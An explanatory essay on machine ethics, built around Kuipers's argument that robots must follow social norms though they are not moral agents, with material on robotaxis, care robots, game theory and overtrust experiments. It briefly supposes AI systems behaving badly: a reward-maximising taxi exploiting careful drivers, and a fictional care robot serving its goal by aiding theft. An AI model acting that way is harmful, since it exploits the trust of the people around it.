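# Why robots in society must behave well, and what that means for machines that are not moral agents

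## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

Machine ethics is the study of how machines that act without moment-to-moment human control should treat people, and of how designers can get them to do so. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers work on it. Much of the early literature dealt with imagined machines, because most real robots were in factories. Robots now drive passengers through city traffic, keep older people company and do chores in homes.

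The largest numbers are on the road. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, operates in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). In California alone, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). In eight cities, riders aged 13 to 17 can hold accounts linked to a parent's, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The Chinese company Baidu has taken its Apollo Go cars to 30 cities, though it is still testing them in some, including London. Baidu (2026) reported that the cars had driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously by the end of October.

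Robots used in care are smaller, and the counts of them are less exact. New York State has placed 900 ElliQ robots, small talking companions with a screen, in older people's homes and has given out more than 40,000 robot pets, according to officials interviewed for CBS News's *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*. A nursing home in Shenzhen has robots that lead tai chi, play Chinese chess and fold clothes, according to Global Times in *How large is China's companion robot market?*. Humanoid robots for the home are also on sale, including 1X's NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

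### The claim

In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers (2018) argues that if robots are to take part in society, people must design them to follow its social norms. He reasons that societies depend on cooperation, cooperation needs trust, and norms protect those who trust from exploitation. He says robots can follow these norms without being "true moral agents", capable of genuinely taking responsibility for what they do.

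The "must" in "robots must behave well" applies to people. Kuipers expects society to exclude a robot that cannot behave as its role requires, and he notes that only its designer, manufacturer or owner would mind. He thinks this is enough to hold the robot to the standard.

Kuipers writes that robots must "understand" norms as well as follow them. In the design he sketches, understanding a norm means recognising where it applies, which does not imply that the robot cares or is a moral agent. The robot compares its present situation with stored earlier cases, each labelled good or bad, then adapts what worked in the good cases and avoids repeating the bad ones.

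### Robots and norms

Kuipers defines a robot as a machine with a body that perceives the world, builds its own model of it and acts to achieve goals. It does not have to look like a person, so a self-driving car counts. People supply the goals and the planning methods, and the robot generates subgoals as needed. For example, when a passenger asks a driverless taxi to go to the station, the car works out for itself when to change lanes, wait behind a cyclist or edge around a parked van. In this limited sense, the robot makes its own decisions.

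Much of the danger comes from subgoals. Kuipers recalls the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a care robot has instructions to keep an old man active and healthy, and pursues that goal by helping him go back to work as a jewel thief. Nothing is wrong with the goal itself, so a designer who checked only the goals would approve the robot.

Kuipers's definition excludes some machines that are called robots, probably including an animatronic dog that is sold as a robot and barks for its owner but plans nothing. The philosopher John Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, separates autonomous robots from telerobots, whose human operators make all the major decisions and do the moral reasoning. NEO has features of both. According to Mondaq, it runs at roughly 60 to 70% autonomy, and a person wearing a headset in California supplies the rest. Ordinary human ethics applies while that person is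 controlling it.

Social norms, as Kuipers uses the term, include morality, convention and law. Driving on the right is a convention that most countries also write into law, while keeping a promise is mostly a matter of morality. People count on strangers to observe all three kinds of norm. *Trust and Cooperation*, a later paper by Kuipers, gives the example of a driver who goes confidently through a green light because other drivers virtually always stop at red. Norms differ between societies, so the behaviour of robots would have to differ too, a complication that Kuipers mentions and sets aside. Norms are also not necessarily good, so following the local ones may not amount to "good conduct", which here means behaviour that meets the standards people may rightly demand.

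### Moral agents, moral patients and blame

In engineering, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), the philosopher Jen Semler defines a moral agent roughly as an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. A two-year-old who wants a biscuit and goes to get it is an agent, but Semler does not count toddlers as moral agents because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness.

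Not everyone defines "moral agent" this way. Semler lists writers who use the term for anyone who is accountable, or for anyone who handles moral matters competently, and she observes that it is possible to have one such feature without another. Sullins's definition is broad enough to include some robots. Whether any robot could meet Semler's definition is disputed, but Kuipers's claim does not depend on the answer.

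A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. *Robots with Moral Status?* (DeGrazia, 2022) describes moral status as mattering morally in one's own right. Most adults are both moral agents and moral patients, while a newborn baby is only a patient. Kuipers's claim is about how robots treat people, so one can accept it without any view on whether people could wrong robots.

To be morally responsible for an act is to be a fit target of praise or blame for it, and causing harm is not enough to make something morally responsible. In a case from the Mondaq article, a home robot misreads a child's movement, extends an arm and cuts the child's face. The robot caused the injury, and Peter Asaro, in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, would call it a causal agent, as every robot is. But Asaro points out that hurricanes also kill people, and nobody regards a hurricane as a moral agent. An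 engineer who knew that the arm misjudged distances and shipped it anyway would be morally responsible.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or put it right, and it can exist without blame. In the United States, the child's family could argue that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that this particular robot left the factory with a defect, or that the seller failed to warn them. A manufacturer can owe damages for a factory defect even if everyone who worked there took care.

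Kuipers doubts that robots can *take* responsibility, by which he means caring about the consequences of failure, such as the loss of freedom, resources or opportunities. Fines and prison work on people partly because people mind them. For machines, the philosopher James Moor (2007) offers a simpler remedy in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, which is to hold the robot causally responsible and then repair it so that it acts better in future. Repairing the robot does nothing for the child, which is one reason why a person or a company has to be liable.

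### Acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty

Kuipers's claim depends on a distinction Immanuel Kant drew in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even an inexperienced child. The child pays the right price whatever the shopkeeper's motive. If he charges it because a reputation for fair dealing is good for business, he acts in accordance with duty. He acts from duty only if he charges it because it is right, and Kant holds that the act has moral worth only in that case.

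Machines fit the first description easily. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, take the case of a cash machine that dispenses the correct amount. It acts consistently with honesty, but no consideration of honesty moves it. Kuipers asks the same of robots in much harder surroundings: conduct that accords with the norms, whatever produces it. (The fit with Kant is loose. Kant's duties are requirements of morality, whereas Kuipers's norms also take in traffic rules and ordinary courtesy.)

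Ignoring motives makes behaviour harder to predict, though. People care about a shopkeeper's motives partly because they help predict whether he will cheat when it would be profitable, say with a tourist who will never come back. People have no such clue with a robot, which may behave well in every situation its designers tried and badly in the next one. Whoever relies on it therefore needs another reason to expect the good behaviour to last.

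### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* classifies machines more finely than "moral agent or mere machine", a division too coarse for sorting actual devices. Much of the later literature has adopted his scheme.

| Kind | What puts a thing in this class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended that | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
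| Implicit ethical agent | Designers have built safety or fairness into its responses, without giving it any ethical principle to consult | A cash machine that pays out the right sum |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical considerations and uses them to work out what to do, even when they conflict | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before acting |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something) | A normal adult human being |

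A present-day robotaxi is most naturally classed as an implicit ethical agent. Its makers want it to obey traffic law and avoid collisions, which doesn't require putting an ethical theory into the software. Asaro calls such a system technologically sophisticated but "morally simplistic", because nobody should get hurt if the design is good and the car acts according to it. It would not take much to change the classification. Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group because that maximises happiness. They class it as a crude explicit agent and think engineers could probably build a very simple version now.

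Companion robots are harder to classify. One that follows fixed rules about medicine reminders and emergency calls is an implicit agent. But if its conversation comes from a large language model, and it can weigh an old woman's wish for privacy against her daughter's wish to know whether she is eating, and act on the result, it looks at least partly explicit. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent might only act *as if* it had general principles. He considered explicit ethical robots futuristic when he wrote, but language models have made the boundary a practical problem.

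A talking toy with a few recorded phrases can comfort or frighten a child, so it is an ethical impact agent, but only that. Adding a filter that blocks violent or sexual replies makes it an implicit agent. A toy whose answers come from a language model raises the same doubt as the companion robot. There is no good reason to regard any of these three machines as a full ethical agent.

Kuipers's claim rules out only the need for full agents. His own design, which uses cases marked good and bad, would make a robot an explicit agent. Moor also recommends aiming for explicit agents, because full agents are too high a target for now and settling for implicit ones is "to be content with too little". But if an implicit agent behaves well enough for its job, as a cash machine does, Kuipers's conclusion gives no reason to ask for more. Fixed responses are less likely to be enough for a robot in a nursery.

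### The guide dog

A well-trained guide dog is a familiar example of good behaviour without moral agency. The dog stops at kerbs, steers its owner around obstacles and lies quietly under restaurant tables. The owner trusts it with her life. People don't suppose that the dog has considered its obligations, and if it led her into the road, they would ask about its training or health before they thought of blaming it.

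Sullins, who brings guide dogs into the debate about robots, draws a different conclusion from them. He describes a relationship between trainer, dog and blind person in which both the trainer and the dog receive praise, and he argues that a good guide dog is morally praiseworthy and may even have some "meagre" responsibilities. The comparison requires only that the dog does not act from moral reasons in Semler's sense, and one can accept that while agreeing that the dog deserves some kind of praise.

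The comparison between a robotaxi and a trained dog stops being useful in several respects. A dog has wants and can suffer, so it is a moral patient and its trainer owes it decent treatment, but we know of nothing comparable in a robotaxi. People have also bred dogs for millennia and have a fair idea of how they go wrong. Driverless cars have been around for only a few years, and their mistakes may be unlike those of a dog or a human driver. A guide dog's handler can also overrule it, while a robotaxi's passengers often could not drive the car if they had to.

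The biggest difference between robots and guide dogs is that what a robot learns can be copied. Every guide dog needs its own training, and one dog's bad habit stays with that dog. Kuipers points out that a robot's expertise could pass to any sufficiently similar robot, and that when cars share the same knowledge, the behaviour of one is evidence about all the others. One car's good record is therefore better evidence about its fleet than one dog's record is about other dogs, but a fault in one car may also be in all the others.

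## Why should a robot behave well if it cannot be blamed?

Blame gives people a reason to behave. A driver who forces his way through traffic risks a fine and other drivers' anger, and he may feel bad afterwards. A driverless car has no such reasons, so if it ought to drive considerately, the reason must lie with the people around it or the people who made it. Kuipers bases his argument on societies' need for trust. Two shorter arguments follow, one based on the harm robots can do and the other on many robots running copies of the same software.

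### The argument from trust

Kuipers's 2018 article contains an argument in six steps:

1. A society gains resources when its members cooperate.
2. Cooperation needs trust.
3. To trust others is to accept being vulnerable to them, because one expects them to behave well.
4. Social norms discourage people from exploiting that vulnerability.
5. Robots are beginning to take part in society, as drivers and carers for example.
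6. So people must design robots to follow the norms and earn trust, or society will shut them out.

Kuipers starts from cooperation, which is how a society gets its resources, and treats morality as one of the mechanisms that make people trustworthy enough to cooperate. People tend to reverse this order, treating morality as the foundation and trust as something built on it.

He gives the example of roads. If everyone could drive anywhere on the road, as people once did, all drivers would have to go slowly and there would still be jams and crashes. A norm about which side to use makes travel quicker and safer for everyone. The benefit is much larger when people can assume that almost no stranger will try to rob or kill them, because they then spend far less on protecting themselves.

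Steps 1 to 4 are about people. To extend the argument to machines, Kuipers needs to show that a robot could exploit people's vulnerability as a dishonest person could. To show this, he uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Police arrest Alice and Bob, partners in crime, and question them separately. Each can stay silent or testify against the other.

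| | Bob stays silent | Bob testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | 1 year each (total 2) | Alice 4, Bob 0 (total 4) |
| **Alice testifies** | Alice 0, Bob 4 (total 4) | 3 years each (total 6) |

If Bob stays silent, Alice gets one year for staying silent and none for testifying. If he testifies, she gets four years for staying silent and three for testifying. Testifying saves her one year in both cases, so it doesn't matter what she thinks he will do. If *q* is the probability that Bob stays silent, Alice can expect 4 − 3*q* years if she stays silent and 3 − 3*q* if she testifies.

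Bob faces the same numbers. If both care only about their own sentences, both testify, and they serve six years between them, the worst total in the table. Game theorists call this pair of choices a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only his or her own choice. If both stayed silent, they would serve two years in total, but that is not an equilibrium, because either could then go free by testifying.

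Kuipers concludes that each player must trust the other if they are to reach the better result. Trust alone is not enough, because if Alice is certain that Bob will stay silent but cares only about her own sentence, she will testify and go free. Both players must also be trustworthy, which here means refusing to go free at the other's expense.

The Public Goods Game has the same structure with more players. Suppose four neighbours each have $10 and can put it into a common pot, which is then doubled and shared equally among all four. If everyone pays in, the $40 becomes $80 and each takes home $20. If one neighbour keeps her $10, the other three's $30 becomes $60 and everyone receives $15, which leaves the free rider with $25. Each dollar paid in returns only 50 cents to the person who paid it, so a player who cares only about her own money never contributes. If all four reason this way,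 they finish with the $10 they started with.

In the slides for a talk, *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, Kuipers adds a game in which one player has to go first. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice gives Bob her money, he can turn the $15 into $40 and then either split it equally or keep it all. If Bob cares only about his own money, he will keep it all. Alice can foresee this, so she keeps her $10, and they have $15 between them instead of $40. This game more closely resembles using a robot, because a passenger has to get into a driverless taxi before finding out how it drives.

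### Why a reward-maximising machine is the danger case

Real people often do better in these games than the theory predicts. They trust strangers not to exploit them, and that trust is often justified. They have grown up with norms and can feel shame or guilt, whereas a machine has only what its designers gave it.

The leading AI textbook, as Kuipers quotes it, defines a rational agent as one that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent prefers an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The definition doesn't require utility to be selfish, but Kuipers objects that designers usually define it as the agent's own reward. A machine working as designed would then testify against Alice or keep her $10.

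A robot has no use for money or freedom, so its "own reward" is whatever quantity its makers designed it to increase. For a robot taxi, that could be the number of trips completed per hour. A taxi built only to raise that number would push into every gap that careful drivers left in front of them. Those drivers would soon stop leaving gaps, much as players in the Public Goods Game stop contributing money when others take advantage of them, and traffic would slow down for everyone, including the taxi.

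### Who minds if the robot is shut out?

Step 6 contains a threat of exclusion, and it is hard to threaten a robot. In *Robot & Frank*, for example, the care robot tells its owner that it doesn't care whether anyone erases its memory. The argument would fail if it depended on the robot fearing exclusion.

Blame can improve how robots behave if it worries their designers, makers or owners. When a city withdraws a robotaxi's permit, the loss falls on the company that runs it, and that company decides how the next version will drive.

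The argument therefore works only if the people behind the robot have something to lose and somebody with the power to exclude the robot notices when it behaves badly. A taxi company with a large fleet and a public permit is much easier to pressure this way than a firm that sells cheap talking toys online and changes its brand name after each scandal.

### The essays of 2022 and 2023

In his 2022 essay *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers attributes the bad outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma to how theorists describe the situation. Their description counts years in prison but leaves out trustworthiness. He adds a term for trustworthiness to each player's utility, worth +1 for staying silent and −1 for testifying. If each year in prison counts as −1, Alice now gets 0 for silence and −1 for testifying when Bob is silent, and −3 for silence and −4 for testifying when he testifies. She does better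 by staying silent in both cases, and so does Bob.

One could object that this is no longer the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kuipers replies that this is his point, because when a "rational" choice is plainly worse than an available alternative, it is a sign that the model is missing something. He still defended this view in Mackenzie's profile of him, *A Focus on Trust*, saying, "It is the model that is wrong, not the math."

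However, the repair is not robust to the choice of values, as Kuipers (2023) acknowledges in *AI and Society*. His version uses rewards in place of prison sentences. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while someone who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If we apply the same +1 and −1 here, a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 whether she cooperates or defects. The temptation to defect has grown from one unit to two, which is just enough to cancel the extra term. A designer who used this method would need to know in advance how strong the temptations would be.

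Other researchers keep utility selfish and have the players meet repeatedly, so that a player who cheats may lose the others' cooperation in later rounds. A strategy called tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, won two well-known tournaments of this kind. Kuipers considers such results fragile. They can change when the number of rounds is finite, since players have no later cooperation to lose in a known last round. They also assume that the same game keeps repeating, but a robotaxi may meet a particular pedestrian only once.

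Step 2, that cooperation needs trust, seems too strong, because partners can also cooperate by watching each other closely. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) treat trust as watching a partner less. They modelled populations of players who copy successful strategies. Players using one of these strategies give up some of their payoff to check their partner's move in every round until the partner has a good enough record, then check only occasionally. Trust of this kind raised cooperation most where checking took a lot from a player's payoff and the temptation to cheat was strong. It made least difference in games where a player gains nothing by cheating a cooperator, unless players sometimes acted by mistake. Kuipers accepts that a credible threat of punishment can produce cooperation without trust, and limits his claim to voluntary cooperation.

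Cooperation needs either trust or a practical substitute for it. That premise is enough for the argument about robots, because checking on them is often impractical. Passengers can't inspect a taxi's software, and a robot that minds children is of little use if a parent has to watch it all day.

In his 2023 essay, Kuipers concedes that, for now, trusting an AI's decisions is like trusting a climbing rope, which people expect to perform reliably by a single fixed standard. He expected this to change as AI systems became more sophisticated and people came to judge them more as they judge each other. But a rope can fail a climber but cannot take advantage of her, so to the extent that a robot is like a rope, the games are a poor model of what can go wrong.

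### The argument from harm

The simplest argument for good conduct is that robots can hurt the people they move among or advise, whatever one thinks about cooperation. People may rightly demand that anyone who puts such a machine among them takes care that it doesn't hurt them, so its designers must make it behave well. Kuipers says in his talk that powerful robots may do great harm even if people set their goals.

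This argument doesn't depend on a theory of trust, and it applies even to people who take no part in cooperation. A baby, or a pedestrian who detests robotaxis, has as strong a claim not to be run over as someone who rides in them. Kuipers can explain norms about caring for people who cannot contribute only indirectly, by saying that members of a community take risks for it because they trust it to look after them if they become helpless. But most of us would say that a robot shouldn't drop a baby because the baby would be hurt.

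The argument from trust is more useful for conduct that injures nobody. A delivery robot that pushes into queues, or a companion robot that promises to remind someone about a phone call and then doesn't, may do little or no harm, but it makes robots harder to live with because people can no longer rely on them in small matters. The two arguments therefore support different kinds of good conduct, so a designer has reason to accept both.

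### The argument from copying

Kuipers treats copying learned skills between robots mainly as an advantage, though he leaves open exactly when it would work. Copying can also spread mistakes from one robot to another.

Suppose a bad habit causes a collision once in every 100,000 trips. A taxi driver who makes 20 trips a day could expect to go almost 14 years before it happened to him. Waymo's cars in California, which complete about 51,000 rides a day, would have such a collision about every two days if they all had the habit. The risk to each passenger is the same, but a single design decision affects as many trips as the habits of thousands of drivers.

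Human drivers also have different faults, so they rarely all go wrong at once. If a fleet's software misreads traffic lights that have lost power, a blackout could disrupt junctions across a city within minutes. Shared selfishness would also be a problem, because a common pot can survive a few free riders but receives nothing if every player is a copy of the same selfish program.

Engineers can also copy a repair to the whole fleet, which a driving school cannot do for its former pupils. Copying therefore gives designers a reason to take more care before release than we ask of a single driver, and to watch closely for faults afterwards.

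### People may trust a robot that doesn't deserve it

Kuipers's talk describes trust as a kind of capital that accumulates slowly and can disappear quickly. If that is right, a maker who wants people's trust has to build robots that behave well. But if people trust badly behaved robots as readily as well-behaved ones, the maker can gain their trust without doing so.

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled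 the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

The main experiment had 26 participants. Wagner, one of the researchers, reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that half had seen the robot guide them efficiently and half had seen it blunder. All 26 followed it. The team then tried worse failures on smaller groups. In one variant the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they came in. Robinette told R&D World that only three of 42 participants, counting those in the variants, used the marked exit.

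These numbers are small, and participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, according to Wagner's slides. Someone who suspects a drill loses little by following the robot. But the researchers had expected people to stop following a robot that had already failed them, as participants in computer simulations had done. They suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) argues that people in emergencies tend to react to a robot without considering how well it performs, so results from calm laboratories may not apply to emergencies.

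*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* later found the same readiness to follow in a larger group. Researchers set off a smoke alarm while 112 unsuspecting people were taking part in an experiment, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. This doesn't show that they were wrong to, since a distant exit can be safer.

Studies without an emergency are more troubling for Kuipers. Wagner's slides describe a follow-up by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The authorities had recently warned the students about security, but 80% let the robot in when it had an excuse. Of the 15 students who said afterwards that they had considered whether it was carrying a bomb, 13 had let it in. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot for families contradicted what participants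 remembered. Many who suspected a malfunction or outside interference were still likely to follow its recommendations. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) tracked people's trust in a robot that bathes patients in bed. Younger adults trusted it less when it began making errors, but their trust returned to its starting level while the errors continued.

Kuipers cites the evacuation experiment in 2018 and concludes that robots must be trustworthy, which is different from saying that people must trust them. Overtrust makes an untrustworthy robot more dangerous. This reply supports the demand for good design, but it doesn't rescue the threat of exclusion in step 6, at least if users are supposed to carry it out. The volunteers in the smoke had good reason to reject the robot that had just led them round in circles, but they followed it. Someone else has to exclude bad robots, using better evidence than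 whether people seem happy to rely on them.

Robinette and colleagues drew the stricter lesson that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*). Perfection is out of reach, and although warnings are more practical, in some of the team's trials people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Robots could also be given less authority. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust as one reason for evacuation robots to keep out of people's way and leave the guiding to others. That may suit a delivery robot caught in a fire, but a robot that looks after children needs some authority over them to do its job.

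### Could a robot simply count everyone's welfare?

The other objection concerns the games, where Alice and Bob do badly because each counts only his or her own sentence. Designers can make a robot count both. If Alice stays silent, the total is 2 or 4 years, depending on what Bob does, and if she testifies, it is 4 or 6. An Alice who wants the lowest total therefore stays silent whatever Bob does, with no need for an extra term for trustworthiness. According to *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (2020), early research on groups of AI systems often took this approach, giving them all the same utility function.

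Kuipers agrees that this is possible in principle, but wrote in 2023 that it is "seldom done". His first reason is practical. Doctors sometimes use formal models to weigh up a treatment, and to build one they have to list the possible outcomes, search the literature for probabilities and ask patients what matters to them. A self-driving car has no time to do this when a child runs into the road. In the design Kuipers proposes, the robot acts on rules and remembered cases, and calculates welfare only when it reviews its decisions later.

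He also doubts that people would like the results. An agent that maximises everyone's welfare may neglect its own family to help strangers who need the resources more, and it can justify repellent acts by the greater good. A care robot built on this principle might leave the old man it looks after because someone across town was worse off. The table also shows that if Alice minimises the total years served and Bob is selfish, she serves four years while he goes free. If she is a robot, her owner or passenger suffers for her generosity, and may not have agreed to it.

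The objection defeats any claim that a utility-maximising machine must behave selfishly. Kuipers doesn't go that far, and he says in his slides that the crux is how to define utility. He disagrees with the objector about what designers should put into a robot that has to act quickly among strangers. Norms have one advantage over welfare calculations here, because the strangers already know them. A cyclist can predict that a car will stop at a red light, but not what it will do if it works out everybody's interests afresh at each junction.

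## Can a robot be a moral agent, and should anyone try to build one?

Kuipers says robots can follow social norms without being moral agents. Some philosophers think robots could be moral agents, and some engineers are trying to build machines that reason about right and wrong. Whether such machines could be moral agents depends partly on what moral agency requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

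### Intentions

The philosopher Deborah Johnson holds that computer systems, including robots, are moral entities but not moral agents. One of her examples is a landmine. The people who designed it and the soldiers who buried it may be far away when it explodes, but it is there only because they intended it to be. A more sophisticated mine might assess its surroundings before detonating, but for Johnson this makes no difference, because people would still have written its rules. She would judge the mine, its designer and its user together, since the mine has no intentions of its own.

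Johnson has also argued, with Keith Miller, that calling computers moral agents is dangerous because the label distances developers from what they have built. Johnson and Miller don't think any hidden fact about computers would settle whether they are moral agents, so they treat the danger as a good reason not to use the label.

In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?*, a philosopher makes a similar case about today's AI agents. These systems come up with unexpected subgoals, but the subgoals have no point apart from the task people set, just as a footballer's run past a defender means nothing unless she is trying to score.

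But evolution and upbringing give people many of their goals too, so a goal's outside origin can't be enough to disqualify a robot. Johnson's side needs some further difference, and a plausible one is that people can question the goals they start with and sometimes give them up. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, say something close to this about current systems, which they think operate within rigid limits set by programmed objectives. They leave open the possibility of a limited kind of artificial moral agency in future.

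### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) set intentions aside and ask at what "level of abstraction" someone is describing a thing, meaning which of its features the description takes into account. An engineer with access to a robotaxi's code can describe each lane change as the output of a calculation. A passenger sees a car that responds to traffic, acts without being told to and adjusts to new conditions. Both descriptions can be correct. The car meets Floridi and Sanders's three criteria for an artificial agent, which are interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, at the passenger's level.

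*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) quotes a definition of a moral agent as an agent capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. By this definition, a robotaxi is a moral agent whether or not it has a mind, because it can run someone over.

This is a much weaker notion than Johnson's because it separates moral agency from moral responsibility. Floridi and Sanders can call the car a moral agent and Johnson can deny it, even if they agree on what the car does and who should answer for it. Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, accepts the definition as a technical term for engineers but warns that words such as "agency" encourage people to think of machines as human.

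### Agency without consciousness

Semler's standard is higher, since her moral agents act from moral reasons and can be responsible for what they do. She argues that even these agents need not be conscious, in the sense of feeling experiences such as the hurt of a burn. She thinks they must be able to use their information in memory and reasoning, but a machine could do that without feeling anything.

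She considers four capacities: intentional action, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, though believing this doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling longing.

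On Semler's account, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Having moral concepts plausibly also includes being able to tell moral rules from conventions. Semler does not claim that existing AI systems meet these conditions.

Semler's examples are persuasive about particular beliefs and desires, but they all involve conscious people. The teacher may want a marker without feeling anything about it, yet her desire may still depend on her having had feelings about other things. Concepts such as equality seem easier for an unfeeling machine to acquire than the concept of pain, which Semler accepts is more closely tied to experience. A robot could learn to predict what hurts people and avoid it, but her opponents are least likely to concede that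 it would therefore understand why hurting them is wrong.

### Membership of the moral community

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) begins with how people hold each other responsible. It follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who took responsible agents to be fitting targets of reactions such as resentment. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts, and he may keep his next promise to avoid being hurt again. He already knew that breaking promises was wrong, so the resentment would have changed his behaviour without adding to his moral knowledge.

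Gogoshin concludes that these practices require only reliable compliance with moral rules. A robot that complied reliably would therefore be a morally responsible agent and a member of the moral community. People who dislike that conclusion could also require sentience for membership. But Gogoshin warns that making the test of responsibility itself stricter would probably exclude many human members.

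But blame seems to depend on more than behaviour. If the man had missed the move because he had collapsed in the bar, his friend's resentment would vanish, although he would still have failed to turn up. People can only infer what is going on in someone else's mind, as Gogoshin points out, but they do infer it, and they change their verdict when they find they were wrong.

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe want to drop this argument. According to Gogoshin, they think the two main camps, one looking for human features in machines and the other for human functions, are confused and impossible to reconcile. They would instead ask which machines should become part of society, and to what extent.

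That approach fits the definition in computer scientist Joanna Bryson's *Limits of Autonomy* (2026), which holds that moral agents are those whom a society considers responsible for their actions. She observes that parrots participate morally in human households but will never participate in human law. A city could similarly let a robotaxi carry passengers but refuse to let its maker blame the car in court. The older questions still matter in places, though, because including a machine in the practice of punishment makes little sense if nothing can count as punishing it.

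### Responsible autonomy

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure thinks experiments can settle part of the dispute. In two papers published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* in late 2026, he defines "responsible autonomy" as a combination of six capacities. Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* explains them with the example of someone who finds a wallet while rushing to work.

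| Capacity | What it involves | The person who finds the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Thinking beyond the present scene | Pictures the owner discovering the loss |
| Endogenous drive | Having needs and goals of one's own | Wants to be at work on time |
| Leeway | Generating different courses of action | Could look for the owner, go to the police or put up a notice |
| Normative self-governance | Inferring what others expect and holding back from violating norms | Doesn't treat the contents as a prize |
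| Diachronic integrity | Keeping to commitments over time | Is as honest today as on other days |
| Experiential ownership | Experiencing a decision as one's own | Recognises that the choice was his or hers |

Each capacity comes in degrees. Verschure proposes testing machines for them with a set of tests called ESRA, which initially assume that a system has none. Researchers would identify the mechanism that seems to provide a capacity, alter it, and check whether the system's decisions changed as predicted. The Brighter Side's *Free will is not an illusion* gives the example of a system that always obeys a rule. A filter might be blocking forbidden outputs, or the system might be weighing the rule against other priorities, and its answers alone may not reveal which. Researchers who can use only the public interface may have to record a capacity as undetermined.

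Verschure finds that no current AI system has responsible autonomy. He applied the framework to two AI security incidents from 2026, concluded that the systems fell short on at least three of the six capacities, and blamed the developers. The systems' goals and norms came from outside, and people could change or override them, as the news agency RBC-Ukraine also reports.

The finding is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. More than 370 studies have tested the theory of the brain that Verschure started from, but most of the experiments on responsible autonomy have not been done. Experiential ownership will be especially hard to test, because a robot could accurately record which movements it had started without experiencing anything. If such a record is enough for experiential ownership, a fairly simple machine could have some of it. If experience is also required, Verschure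 disagrees with Semler, and it is unclear how altering a mechanism would reveal that experience.

### What the answer would change

The arguments for good conduct from trust, harm and copying do not depend on any claim about a robot's mind. If Johnson is right, they still apply to the people who design and use the robot. Floridi and Sanders would call the same robot a moral agent, but that label would not make it responsible for what it does, so its designers would have as much to do as before. Kuipers already wants society to decide which robots to admit partly by how they behave, and Behdadi and Munthe's proposal is close to this.

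Kuipers separates behaving well from being able to take responsibility. On Gogoshin's view, a robot that reliably behaved well would already be responsible, and it would still have at least as much reason to behave well as it does on Kuipers's view.

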